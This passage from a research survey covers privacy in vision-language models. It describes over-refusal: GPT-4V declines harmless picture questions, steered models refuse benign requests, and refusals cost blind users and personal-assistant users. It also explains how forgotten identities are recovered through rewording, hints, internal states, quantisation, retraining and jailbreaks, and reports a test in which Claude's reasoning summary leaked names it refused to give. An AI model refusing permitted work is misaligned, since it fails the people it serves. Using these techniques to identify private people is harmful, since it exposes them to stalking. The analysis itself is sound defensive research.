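The bookkeeper differs from both the invented people and the celebrities. Sun and colleagues taught the models about each invented person with around 167 questions and answers, and celebrities appear in a huge number of captioned photographs, but she appears in only two, among billions of others. What the model learned about her might be weak and easy to remove, or so faint that no standard question would show whether it was gone. A closer test would add a few captioned photographs of invented people to the original training data, train one VLM with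 them and another without, and compare the two after unlearning. Each comparison would require two full training runs, the expense unlearning is meant to avoid.

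## Can a forgotten identity be recovered?

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary questions can still elicit information about a person the model was supposed to have forgotten. Someone determined to recover the bookkeeper's address can use stronger methods, depending on their access to the model.

Users of commercial products usually have only chat access. They can reword the question, add hints, upload other photographs and ask many times. Anyone can download the weights (the model's parameters) of open models such as LLaVA and Qwen, and can then also examine the probabilities behind each answer, look at what happens inside the model before it answers, or store the weights at lower precision. With some data and a graphics processor, they can also fine-tune the model.

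### Rewording the question

*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIUBench to test unlearning against attempts to recover forgotten identities. The researchers gave 400 computer-generated faces invented names, addresses, health records and criminal histories, and used GPT-4o to write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned two VLMs on all 8,000 pairs, then made the models forget 20 of the people.

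FIUBench includes two privacy attacks. For adversarial extraction, GPT-4o rewords each question three times, and the score is the average share of the correct answer's keywords that appear in the model's responses. Membership inference tests whether an answer was in the training data by examining the words in it to which the model assigns the lowest probability, because a memorised answer should contain few low-probability words. A higher score suggests that the model still retains the answer.

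The table shows results for the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B. Utility combines its knowledge of other people with its general abilities.

| Method | Keywords, original question | Keywords, reworded question | Membership inference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught about the 20 people | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 | 42.5 |
| Gradient difference | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 61.6 |
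| KL minimisation | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 78.2 |
| Learning to refuse | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Rewording recovered little, raising the keyword score by at most seven points in either model. The model trained with gradient ascent scored within a point of the model that had never learned about these people, but it lost more than half of its utility.

The model that learned to refuse revealed the fewest keywords but had by far the highest membership inference score. Ma and colleagues conclude that it still had the information. They are probably right, but they say they calculated the score on "the generated answer". If this means the model's own answer, a high score could partly reflect how confidently the model refuses.

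The researchers also tested two situations that matter for real requests. Forgetting was harder when they reduced the forget set to four people. Unlearning from written descriptions, for developers who no longer have the original questions and answers, preserved more utility but left a membership inference score of 50.1.

### Adding a hint

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia et al., 2026) tested 13 methods on celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B already recognised. The model had to forget three celebrities and remember seven. The researchers then asked it for the names again, adding a vague hint about each person's profession or public role.

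After unlearning with RMU, the model named the forgotten celebrities in 46% of photographs without the hint and 79% with it. For SLUG, which changes a single layer, the figures were 4% and 33%. The hint also helped the original model, which went from 77% to 90%, so not all of the increase after unlearning is evidence that the unlearning failed. The hint had no effect after unlearning with MMUnlearner or with HFRU, which changes only the image encoder. The model never named the celebrities after MMUnlearner and named them 0.3% of the time after HFRU.

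A user with a list of the bookkeeper's colleagues could ask the model about one name at a time. When the researchers asked whether a photograph showed a particular forgotten celebrity, the MMUnlearner model answered yes for 41% of the photographs and the HFRU model for 4%. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which introduced HFRU, argues that changing only the language decoder suppresses the name while the encoder still represents the face. However, the same five researchers wrote both papers. They also never paired a photograph with a wrong name, so some of the yes answers may come from a general tendency to agree.

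### Looking inside the model

Researchers can convert a model's internal state after each layer into a list of likely next words. "Elmsworth" might rank highly in a middle layer's list even if the model's final answer is "I don't know".

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) measured how often an attacker could recover deleted answers. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 general-knowledge questions about pictures, such as which sport people play with an object in the picture. They used low-rank adaptation to delete answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B had learned in its original training. A simulated attacker then made 20 guesses per question, and the attack succeeded if any guess was right.

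The table shows the percentage of deleted answers that attackers recovered. Attackers with chat access used a reworded question and a newly generated picture with the same answer. For attackers who read the model's internal states, the table gives the result of the most successful of three methods.

| Defence | Chat access | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to say "I don't know" | 78.9 | 93.0 |
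| Learning a false answer | 48.5 | 47.7 |
| Making the right answer less likely | 45.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, with reworded questions in training | 32.2 | 19.5 |
| Making internal states more uncertain | 43.1 | 18.5 |
| Head Projection | 15.7 | 13.3 |

Head Projection worked best. It trains the model to keep the answer out of the top candidates in several layers as well as in the final output. Patil and colleagues emphasise that recovery from internal states fell from 30% to 3.6%, but another method of reading those states still recovered 13.3% of answers.

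Fine-tuning the model on random, unrelated data also made Head Projection less effective. Recovery from internal states rose from 3.6% to 12.1% in the paper's main results, or to 5.2% in a second table.

Recovery also depended on which part of the model the researchers edited. When they applied Head Projection to the projector instead of the language model, chat access was enough to recover 57.3% of the answers.

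These rates may not carry over to private facts about people. An attacker with twenty guesses will sometimes name the right sport by luck, but would rarely guess a street address. But the bookkeeper would not be much safer if an attacker had a list of 20 addresses that included hers.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested only text models, using invented personal details. A model trained to refuse questions about people's blood types was wrong 85% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the eight types. When the researchers read the answers directly from the model's probabilities, only 10% were wrong, so refusal training had apparently left the information almost intact.

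### Storing the weights less precisely

People often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, a process called quantisation. It can also undo unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on text models, gives the distance between neighbouring values after rounding to N bits as

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

If the weights range from −1 to 1, the rounding step Δ is 0.125 with four bits and about 0.008 with eight. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. With four bits, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With eight bits, they round to about 0.297 and 0.313, so the change remains. Unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities make many such small changes.

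The first report of the problem, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), describes a text model that kept only 13% of its original knowledge of some books after unlearning. Quantisation raised this to about 89%. Later work on text models found that eight-bit quantisation mostly preserves the unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantisation one of the easiest attacks, since it needs no training data, special prompts or further optimisation. A user could even undo the unlearning by accident when quantising the model to run on a laptop.

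The problem may be partly a software fault. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) found that common unlearning code stores weights in a format that can't record very small changes. As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights being trained never change, and many of the remaining changes are small enough for four-bit rounding to erase. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes a different kind of update that should survive rounding better.

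Quantisation may also matter less for personal details than for passages from books. Hu and colleagues found that quantisation alone recovered little of the private information they had invented.

The evidence on VLMs is thinner. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that seemed to have forgotten fictional people still seemed to have forgotten them after quantisation. They scored 13 measures of forgetting on how well their results held up, and 11 scored at least 0.9 out of 1. This suggests that quantisation seldom restored much of what LLaVA-1.5-7B had seemed to forget.

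However, some of these measures are poor at detecting knowledge. Multiple-choice accuracy, which many results in earlier sections rely on, separated models that had learned the facts from those that hadn't with an AUC of only 0.60, not much better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also combined the results of quantisation, retraining, rewording and other attacks into one robustness score. Gradient ascent scored highest, at 0.881, but it left the model with a utility of 0.066 out of 1, so the model had little ability left to attack. The score is hard to interpret because a model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.759 and one that had never learned the facts scored 0.776.

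### Retraining the model

Lin, Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned their unlearned models on photographs of the three forgotten celebrities. The table shows how often the models then named these celebrities correctly in test photographs. The column headings give the percentage of the available photographs used for fine-tuning. If these came from the training set, 1% is about four photographs per person and 25% is about 100.

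| Method | After unlearning | Retrained on 1% | Retrained on 10% | Retrained on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3 | 87.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 96.7 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 45.3 |

This doesn't prove that the names were still in the models, because the retraining supplied them again. Even a model that has never seen these people may easily learn three names from a few photographs. The high figures at 25% may also be misleading. By then, the HFRU model's accuracy in naming the other celebrities' photographs had fallen from 99% to 47%, so it may have started giving the three names to everyone.

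The results for the other seven celebrities are stronger evidence. Unlearning with SLUG had accidentally reduced the model's accuracy on them from 81% to 21%. Retraining on about a dozen photographs of the three forgotten people raised it to 82%, although the retraining data contained nobody else. With RAZOR, retraining raised it from 40% to 83%. The models had evidently kept these names and only stopped producing them.

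Retraining on unrelated images sometimes restored forgotten names, although the paper concludes that it doesn't. After UNDIAL, a method that lowers the probability of the target's name, the model named the forgotten celebrities 0.3% of the time. After retraining on 200 unrelated images, it named them 27% of the time. For RMU, the figure rose from 46% to 71%. However, the retraining used the original model's answers as targets, and an attacker who had the original model could ask it for the names directly.

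Results for text models are also mixed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten content even when the data don't include it. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a method for removing knowledge of dangerous biology. The removal almost completely withstood both retraining on harmless data and quantisation. Fine-tuning directly on the removed subject remained the strongest attack.

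Some VLM unlearning methods also resist retraining better than others. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining on 20% of the forgotten data raised accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

### After the weights are public

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the bookkeeper asks for deletion after the release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who kept the old version can still use it to identify the bookkeeper without attacking the new one. Hu and colleagues point out that methods that leave the weights unchanged don't help here either, because users can skip the extra step these methods add.

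Even perfect removal wouldn't stop later users from adding people to the model. The first stage of FIUBench does this with ordinary fine-tuning. The two VLMs could answer almost nothing about the 400 invented people beforehand, and afterwards their answers scored 86 and 82 out of 100. The same process would work with a company's staff page, which already pairs faces with names. A user could also improve the model's face matching, as FaceLLM did, and then compare the photograph from the fair with portraits of people it was never trained on.

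A developer who releases weights can therefore promise only that the released version doesn't contain certain information. A company that keeps its weights private controls every later update and can check what users ask.

### When the deletion gives something away

Li and colleagues found that LLaVA describes strangers vaguely or guesses a common first name. Suppose a user uploads 30 staff portraits and asks where each person lives. The model guesses a town for 29 of them but returns "I cannot answer that" for the bookkeeper. The user has reason to suspect that the model once had information about her and that she asked for its removal. Someone looking for a person in hiding might find this refusal more useful than a wrong address.

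In FIUBench, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave 14.8% of the keywords when it had never learned about the people, presumably through lucky guesses and common words, but only 0.3% after learning to refuse. Garbled answers would also differ noticeably from those of a model that had never learned about the people. One strange answer proves little, since it could also come from a general safety rule or from damage caused by deleting someone else. A consistent difference across many questions would be harder to explain in those ways.

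With access to the weights, an attacker may be able to recover the information itself. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL term to make a text model forget some postcodes, and it then answered questions about them with nonsense. But the update had made the right postcodes so unlikely that the researchers could identify them by their low probability. They recovered about 97% of this information, measured by matching characters, although the test covered only five invented people. A model that had never seen the postcodes showed no such pattern. NPO, which makes smaller updates once an answer has become unlikely, left a much weaker pattern.

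To avoid this disclosure, a developer has to make the model respond to a photo of the bookkeeper as it would to a photo of a stranger. Single Image Unlearning attempts this by using random new names. Another option is to have the model refuse to identify anyone, so that a refusal does not distinguish her from anyone else.

### Whether a higher cost is enough

A developer could reply that imperfect unlearning can still be worthwhile. Most people who upload a stranger's photograph will not examine the model's internal states, and many will give up after a few wrong answers.

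This reply is convincing for casual users with only chat access. Chat attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time against Head Projection, compared with 45.5% against a method that only makes the answer less likely, and users who don't know the answer still have to choose among their 20 guesses. The reply is less convincing for users who download the model, because four-bit rounding takes them almost no effort. A developer would have to show that the unlearning survives rounding before claiming that it deters these users.

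MMUnlearner withstood retraining on about 40 photographs per person, and a stranger who has only the picture from the fair has just one of the bookkeeper. The stranger would also have to know her name already to retrain the model to produce it. Retraining on other people is the greater danger, since a dozen photographs of three celebrities were enough to restore the model's ability to identify seven others.

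The reply hardly applies to an organisation that wants to identify people on a large scale. Such an organisation could use a specialised face recognition system, which would be faster and more accurate than an unlearned VLM.

A former partner of the bookkeeper could have hundreds of photographs of her, know her name, and want only her new address. Retraining a model to recognise her might bring back other facts it had linked to her face. Lin, Jia and colleagues tested only whether names came back, so their results don't show how likely other facts are to return.

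## How reliably do models refuse to identify people?

Unlearning deals with one person at a time and needs data about that person, whereas a model that declines every request to identify someone protects everyone, including people the developer has never heard of. But this protection is only as reliable as the refusals, and refusing every request also turns away users with good reasons for asking.

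### From blurred faces to refusals

In 2023, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was at first masking faces in images uploaded to GPT-4V so that the model couldn't process them. Blind people who used the model through the Be My Eyes app stopped getting detailed descriptions of the people around them.

Be My Eyes warned users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (September 2023) that the app might leave out faces or fail to process some pictures. It stressed that it was asking for descriptions of faces, not for identification, which it said raised complicated legal issues. Without descriptions, blind users couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

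A week later, OpenAI published its rules for GPT-4V. The model would refuse to say who was in a picture or whether two pictures showed the same person. It would also refuse most questions about traits such as age and race. OpenAI hoped to "someday" find a way to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

Unlike refusal, blurring can't be bypassed by rewording the question, because the model never receives the blurred details. But the blur has to be strong enough to hide the person's identity, and it also hides facial expressions such as smiles. It protects people only in products that use it. According to The Decoder, Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people, while the company's Lens search tool correctly identified Sam Altman. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces and then recommended other ways to search for the person.

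### How developers produce a refusal

Most refusals come from extra training after a model has learned from web data. OpenAI describes using this training to make GPT-4V refuse requests for ungrounded inferences, such as guessing someone's personality from a photograph. Testers collected such requests, and OpenAI paired them with the answer it wanted, a one-sentence apology. After training on these examples, GPT-4V refused 100% of such requests in internal tests. The share of refusals in the short style OpenAI wanted rose from 7.5%, but only to 50%.

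OpenAI also used preference training, which makes a model more likely to give answers that human trainers prefer. If trainers prefer a refusal over an answer that names the person, the model learns to refuse similar requests. Because it learns from examples rather than a definition of identification, it can misjudge which requests to refuse.

OpenAI trained its later models to reason about its policies before answering. With GPT-5, it moved from "hard refusals" to "safe completions", which are meant to answer without breaking any rule. For the photograph from the school fair, a safe completion could describe the stall without naming the woman behind it.

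Giving a model a written instruction takes less work than training it, but the results are less predictable. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) added a privacy reminder to the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They tested three versions of LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, each built on a different language model. Two versions refused every request, including harmless ones. The third refused none of the questions about tables of personal details, but 29% of those about pictures that combined a face with printed details.

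Developers can also run separate filters. OpenAI used software to read any text in an uploaded image and check it against the company's policies, because users had hidden forbidden requests in screenshots. A filter could also look for names in a model's answers, but it would have trouble telling whether the model had recognized a face or repeated a name the user had typed.

### What companies report

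OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for ordinary requests to identify people and for adversarial ones meant to get around the refusal. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Requests | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The card doesn't give the number of requests or describe the adversarial ones. If each score were the chance of a refusal and every attempt were independent, someone who made ten adversarial attempts would get at least one answer, possibly a wrong one, 40% of the time from o3, 72% from o4-mini and 93% from o1.

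OpenAI's later system cards include less information about identification. The image tests in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not identification. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same family of image tests. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists adversarial prompts much better than earlier models, but the fixed set of prompts in the card covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The improvement may well extend to photographs of people, though these results don't show that.

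Anthropic's rule against using Claude to name people in images, described earlier, doesn't show how often Claude refuses.

For other companies, the evidence comes mainly from outside tests. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 with a specialised system on 4,000 pairs of faces. It includes answers from both models about whether two pictures show the same person, a question OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse two years earlier.

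Users sometimes ask a model why it refused, but its explanation is not evidence about its training or abilities. A model can output "I can't identify or recognize people in images" because similar sentences appeared in its training data, whether or not the claim is true. This also applies to detailed explanations. Grok-4 gave facial proportions to support one of its comparisons, including the distance between the eyes as a percentage of face width, but there is no evidence that it measured them.

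### Refusals for famous and unknown people

PII-VisBench, the benchmark by Shahariar and colleagues, tests whether refusals depend on how visible a person is online. It has 50 people at each of four levels:

- **High visibility:** famous people whose names return the most search results.
- **Medium visibility:** people such as academics and regional celebrities.
- **Low visibility:** real people whose photographs return few or no matches in an image search.
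- **Zero visibility:** artificial faces that belong to nobody.

The researchers asked 18 open models about 20 attributes of each person, from eye colour to passport number, for a total of 4,000 questions per model. Three automatic judges classified each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows the average refusal rate in percent for some of the models.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
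| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.3 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemma3-27B (Google) | 40.6 | 41.5 | 59.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B (Meta) | 88.7 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 95.1 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| Average of all 18 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 69.0 | 66.4 |

Refusal rates depended far more on the model than on the person's visibility. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused to answer about a third of the questions, and InternVL3-14B refused about 95%. Larger and newer models weren't reliably stricter. Qwen3-32B refused less often than Qwen3-8B, and InternVL3.5-8B refused about 80% of questions, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

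Shahariar and colleagues suggest that models refuse questions about famous people less often because they have memorised facts about those people. This can't fully explain the differences in refusal rates, because Qwen3-32B refused 69% of questions about low-visibility people and 56% about artificial faces, although it presumably recognised neither. The pictures came from different collections, so their style may also have affected the results.

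Refusal rates also varied with the information requested. On average, the models refused 90% of requests for a social security number and 80% of requests for an address, but only 40% of questions about race and 14% about gender. They refused to name low-visibility people 76% of the time and famous people 47% of the time.

Refusals are difficult to count. One judge classified 28% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers about famous people as refusals, while another classified 82% that way. The difference may come from answers such as "the address is not visible", which reveal nothing but don't clearly decline the request.

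The benchmark's other measure is the conditional disclosure rate:

cPDR = 100 × (answers containing personal information) / (answers that were not refusals)

The disclosure rate among answered questions averaged 9.10% for high-visibility people, 8.86% for medium, 5.34% for low and 6.46% for zero. Some of the results don't fit that definition. By the relevant judge's count, InternVL3-14B refused 98.5% of the 1,000 questions about low-visibility people, leaving about 15 answers. The paper reports a rate of 0.23% for these, but a single disclosure among 15 answers would be nearly 7%, or about 2% if it happened in only one of the three test runs.

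The published rates look more like shares of all the questions. If so, about 28% of the unrefused answers about famous people contained personal information, as did about 22% of those about low-visibility people. The gap between the two groups would be smaller than the paper's figures suggest, and an unrefused answer would be more likely to contain personal information.

### Invented names and addresses

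Any address a model gives for an artificial face must be made up. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a disclosure rate of 25.9% for artificial faces and 26.1% for famous people, so it evidently answered these questions whether or not it had any information about the person.

Shahariar and colleagues checked the accuracy of 400 responses about names and dates of birth, 100 for each of four levels of public visibility. Seven were correct for famous people, two for medium-visibility people and none for the other two groups. The count for low-visibility people could be too low. The researchers checked responses by searching the web, but they had chosen these people because a search found little about them, so they may have been unable to confirm a correct name.

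A false identification can direct unwanted attention at a stranger, as with the other parent at the school. A user who keeps asking and gets three different names may bother three people.

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI was concerned that the model might invent a person's name, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI researcher told the New York Times the model might also get a person's role right, such as chief executive, but give the wrong name. That mistake would be harder to notice because part of the answer is true.

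Models differ in how readily they make things up. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some language models often answer "unknown" about people they don't recognise, while others always write a confident biography. In an OpenAI test of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and o1 47%, but o3 also invented answers about twice as often (33% compared with 16%). OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. These tests used text, so they don't measure mistakes in recognising faces.

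Refusal has an advantage over some unlearning methods here, because it doesn't replace a correct name with somebody else's.

### Rewording and jailbreaks

Shahariar and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 reword the questions. Strict models mostly kept refusing, but refusal rates fell by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points for some of the small SmolVLM models. The average disclosure rate rose from 9.10% to 13.04% for famous people and from 5.34% to 8.19% for low-visibility people. SmolVLM-2B's overall rate rose from 4.7% to 16.8%. Ordinary differences in how users word their questions can therefore increase disclosure without anyone intending an attack.

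The researchers then tried seven kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks included role-play, requests split into parts, and demands for a particular style or format. The table shows average refusal rates in percent over all four levels of visibility.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 63 |
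| Gemma3-4B | 41 | 67 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 54 |

Jailbreaks are meant to reduce refusals, and they did in the two stricter models, but they seem to have increased refusals in the other two. The paper's text describes two of the attacks as the best at getting models to comply, which conflicts with the refusal rates of 85% to 100% that its table gives for them.

The researchers also cut off every answer after 20 tokens, about 15 English words. A jailbroken model might write an introduction before giving any personal details, and the test would then miss them. These figures are therefore poor evidence that any of the models can withstand a determined user.

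### Steering a model towards refusal

Zhang, Akkus and colleagues developed a way to strengthen refusal without further training. It relies on the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a request. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers gave the language model inside a VLM sentences with and without personal information, and told it which kind each one was.
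2. They recorded the internal states at every layer, paired the two kinds of sentence at random, and subtracted one state from the other.
3. For each layer, they found the direction **v** along which these differences varied most. They took this to represent the idea of sensitive personal information.
4. They added this direction to the weights of selected later layers:

W_new = W + c·**v**

The number c controls the strength of the change. If the change works, the model treats a question about an address on an ID card as sensitive and declines to answer. The directions distinguished the two kinds of sentence more than 95% of the time. But the researchers had labelled the sentences in the prompt, so the directions may partly represent the labels rather than the personal information.

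The table shows the range of refusal rates, in percent, across the three versions of LLaVA-NeXT. The reminders are short texts telling the model not to handle personal information.

| Method | Requests for personal details | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Reminder in the system message | 0 to 100 | 0 or 100 |
| Reminder in the user's prompt | 51 to 92 | 0 to 1 |
| Steering | 85 to 100 | 0 to 1 |

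Steering gave an average refusal rate of 93.3%. On scans of real documents, the steered models refused 91% to 97% of requests for personal information and wrongly refused 0.5% to 6.5% of other requests.

The researchers counted nonsense as refusal, since changing the weights too much can garble a model's answers. The 93.3% may therefore include some answers from a damaged model. Refusal rates for both sensitive and harmless requests also changed sharply within a narrow range of the setting c. In some failures, the model used the person's name and appearance to guess where they lived, rather than reading out the printed address.

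These tests don't measure face recognition, because the personal details were printed in the images and the model only had to read them. Steering might stop a model from reading the bookkeeper's badge to a stranger, but it might also stop it from reading a blind woman her own address on a letter, and the tests would count that refusal as a success.

### What refusal costs

GPT-4V's early refusals were often hard to explain. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) tested the model on 20 ordinary questions about pictures, and the model refused four. It refused to answer which side of a photograph a man was on, but it answered whether a man seemed to be sitting. Neither answer would have identified anybody. Twenty questions are too few to give a reliable refusal rate.

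Over-refusal affects blind users more than most. A sighted person at a fair can see that the woman at the seedling stall is smiling, and that she is the same woman who was at the gate. A blind visitor might need a model to find out either of these things. Describing the smile doesn't require identifying her, but recognising her as the woman from the gate is face verification, which OpenAI's 2023 rules prohibited.

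A personal photo assistant has the same problem. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 VLMs on 111 people, animals, objects and characters that a user might want a model to remember. The model first gets either a description or two reference pictures, then answers questions about new pictures, such as whether the same person appears in them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when there is no other conversation between the introduction and the questions.

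| Subject | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Questions about people's preferences | 52.8 | 37.0 |
| Recognising animals | 69.2 | 73.4 |
| Recognising objects | 75.7 | 79.1 |

Commercial models did better than open ones on pets and belongings but worse on people. Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety training, citing examples of Claude and GPT-4o avoiding the question. Safety training probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because after ten rounds of unrelated conversation the commercial models also did worse on animals and objects. Most of the people in the benchmark were characters in films, so some models may have refused because they recognised a famous actor.

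The benchmark counts it as a failure when a model doesn't identify a person, but a privacy test would count that as a success. Recognizing a user's grandmother in a new picture takes the same ability as matching a bookkeeper to her staff portrait. The two cases differ only in whether the person has agreed to be identified, which the model can't tell from either picture.

Identification is easiest to justify for public figures. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one user objected that the model wouldn't recognise even famous people who had died. Someone replied that it is hard to decide who counts as a public figure, and favoured refusing to identify anyone. In 2023, OpenAI asked whether a model should identify Alan Turing from a photograph, and left the question open.

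### Letting people opt in

Describing people without naming them would give the blind users part of what they asked for, but it would not tell them which friend has just come in.

Consent-based enrolment could cover that too. A friend would agree to be recognised and add a few photographs to the user's private gallery. The assistant would compare each new face only with that gallery and describe everyone else without a name, so it would call the bookkeeper "a woman in a green apron" unless she had agreed to join.

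This could also reduce mistakes, because small galleries produce fewer false matches. Suppose the gallery contains 20 people and the assistant matches faces as accurately as Gemma4-31B did on LFW. At a false match rate of 1.30%, it would mistake about 23% of strangers for someone in the gallery. At a rate of 0.1%, it would mistake about 2% of strangers, but would miss 7% of same-person pairs. A blind user would probably prefer the stricter setting, since greeting a stranger as a brother is worse than asking who is there.

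Confirming consent is the hard part. The bookkeeper's former partner could enrol her from old photographs without asking her. A developer could require each person to confirm from their own account, with a photograph taken at that moment. That would make secret enrolment harder, but it would also exclude people without a smartphone, relatives who have died, and young children, whose parents would have to decide for them.

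Like an approved list of names, enrolment protects people only within the company's own product, because the underlying model must still be able to compare faces.

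## What happens when the model uses context or web search instead of the face?

An assistant that names only enrolled friends could still read the bookkeeper's badge and the school's banner to a stranger, or look up the fair online. Removing her from the training data wouldn't prevent either.

### Why a few clues can be enough

Each clue rules out most of the people who might be in the picture. If there are N candidates at first and each clue fits a share p of them, the expected number left is

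N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

provided that the clues are independent. Suppose one woman in 200 has the first name on the badge. In a country with 20 million women, the badge alone leaves 100,000 candidates. If the banner narrows the group to 600 women connected with the school, the badge leaves three. The true number may be somewhat higher, because women of about the same age often share popular names.

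The model still needs a surname, which it might find in a published list of helpers. Reading a badge, choosing a search term and connecting two records are general skills the model also uses to sort receipts or plan a trip, so a developer can't remove them to protect one person.

Posts by relatives can also be enough to identify someone. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a mother who posted a video of herself singing with her young daughter. The girl's face was visible, but her mother hadn't named her in that video or in earlier posts. Meta's AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" When the mother selected it, the AI named the girl and her sister, who wasn't in the video. The answer seemed to draw on years of posts by grandparents and other relatives.

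This is one family's experience, supported by screenshots. A stranger might have received a different answer if some of the relatives' posts were visible only to friends. But the child was a private individual, and the product itself suggested identifying her.

### How well models link evidence about one person

MultiPriv, the benchmark of 40 fictional people, measures how well models connect separate records. Sun and colleagues wrote 7,414 questions in English and Chinese, divided into nine tasks. Four test perception, such as finding a face or copying a number from a card. The other five test reasoning about who the evidence belongs to.

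Refusals and wrong answers both count as failures. The researchers also calculated how often each model was right when it did answer. The table shows results for the reasoning tasks, in percent.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87 | 88 | 1 |
| Llama-4 | 84 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83 | 87 | 4 |
| QvQ-72B | 63 | 70 | 9 |
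| GPT-4o | 56 | 92 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 91 | 45 |

GPT-5 gave about half as many correct answers as Qwen3-VL, but it was slightly more accurate when it answered. Its low overall score therefore comes mostly from refusals. The figures for answered questions may overstate the accuracy of both OpenAI models, because the models could have refused the harder questions.

Most models rarely refused. The average refusal rate was between 4% and 11% for the reasoning tasks, and about 8% for matching known attributes to the right person. Refusals depended on the language of the question. GPT-5 refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones, while Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, refused 28% of the Chinese questions and 8% of the English ones.

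GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest reasoning setting to 68% at the highest, and its score fell from 50% to 10%. Sun and colleagues conclude that more reasoning made it more careful about privacy. But refusals can't explain the whole drop in score, because GPT-5 would have scored about 29% if it had answered the remaining 32% of questions with 91% accuracy. It must also have given more wrong answers, or evasive ones that the researchers didn't count as refusals.

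Size made little difference among the Qwen3-VL models. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 87.1% and the one with 32 billion scored 87.4%, so a model small enough for an ordinary computer can do this kind of linking.

These scores reflect more than contextual identification, since some of the evidence is faces and fingerprints. The benchmark also doesn't test web search or agents that collect evidence themselves.

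### A small test of Claude with search

In an informal test in 2026, a user showed Claude Opus 4.6 five photographs of public figures and asked who was in them. The user usually presented the question as a trivia quiz or research. Claude had a search tool, and the user could read a summary of its reasoning.

Claude refused to name two of the five people, an actor and a political commentator, but its reasoning summary contained both names. Claude had used search to work out which conference the commentator's picture showed. It named a third person, a YouTuber, in its first answer, after using clues such as a companion's T-shirt. For the last two, an author in an office and a fitness expert against the sky, neither the answer nor the summary contained a name.

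The tester concluded that Claude relied more on context than on faces. Five photographs are too few to establish this, and the test had no controls, such as removing the signs or clothing from a picture to see whether Claude still gave the name. The questions contained different hints, and the five people may not have been equally well represented in Claude's training data. The summary also isn't a reliable record of how the model arrived at a name. It listed the actor's tattoos and build, but his face may have contributed too.

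The test included no private individuals, so it can't show how often Claude would identify someone like the bookkeeper. It does show that a user who can open the reasoning summary gets the name even when Claude refuses in its final answer.

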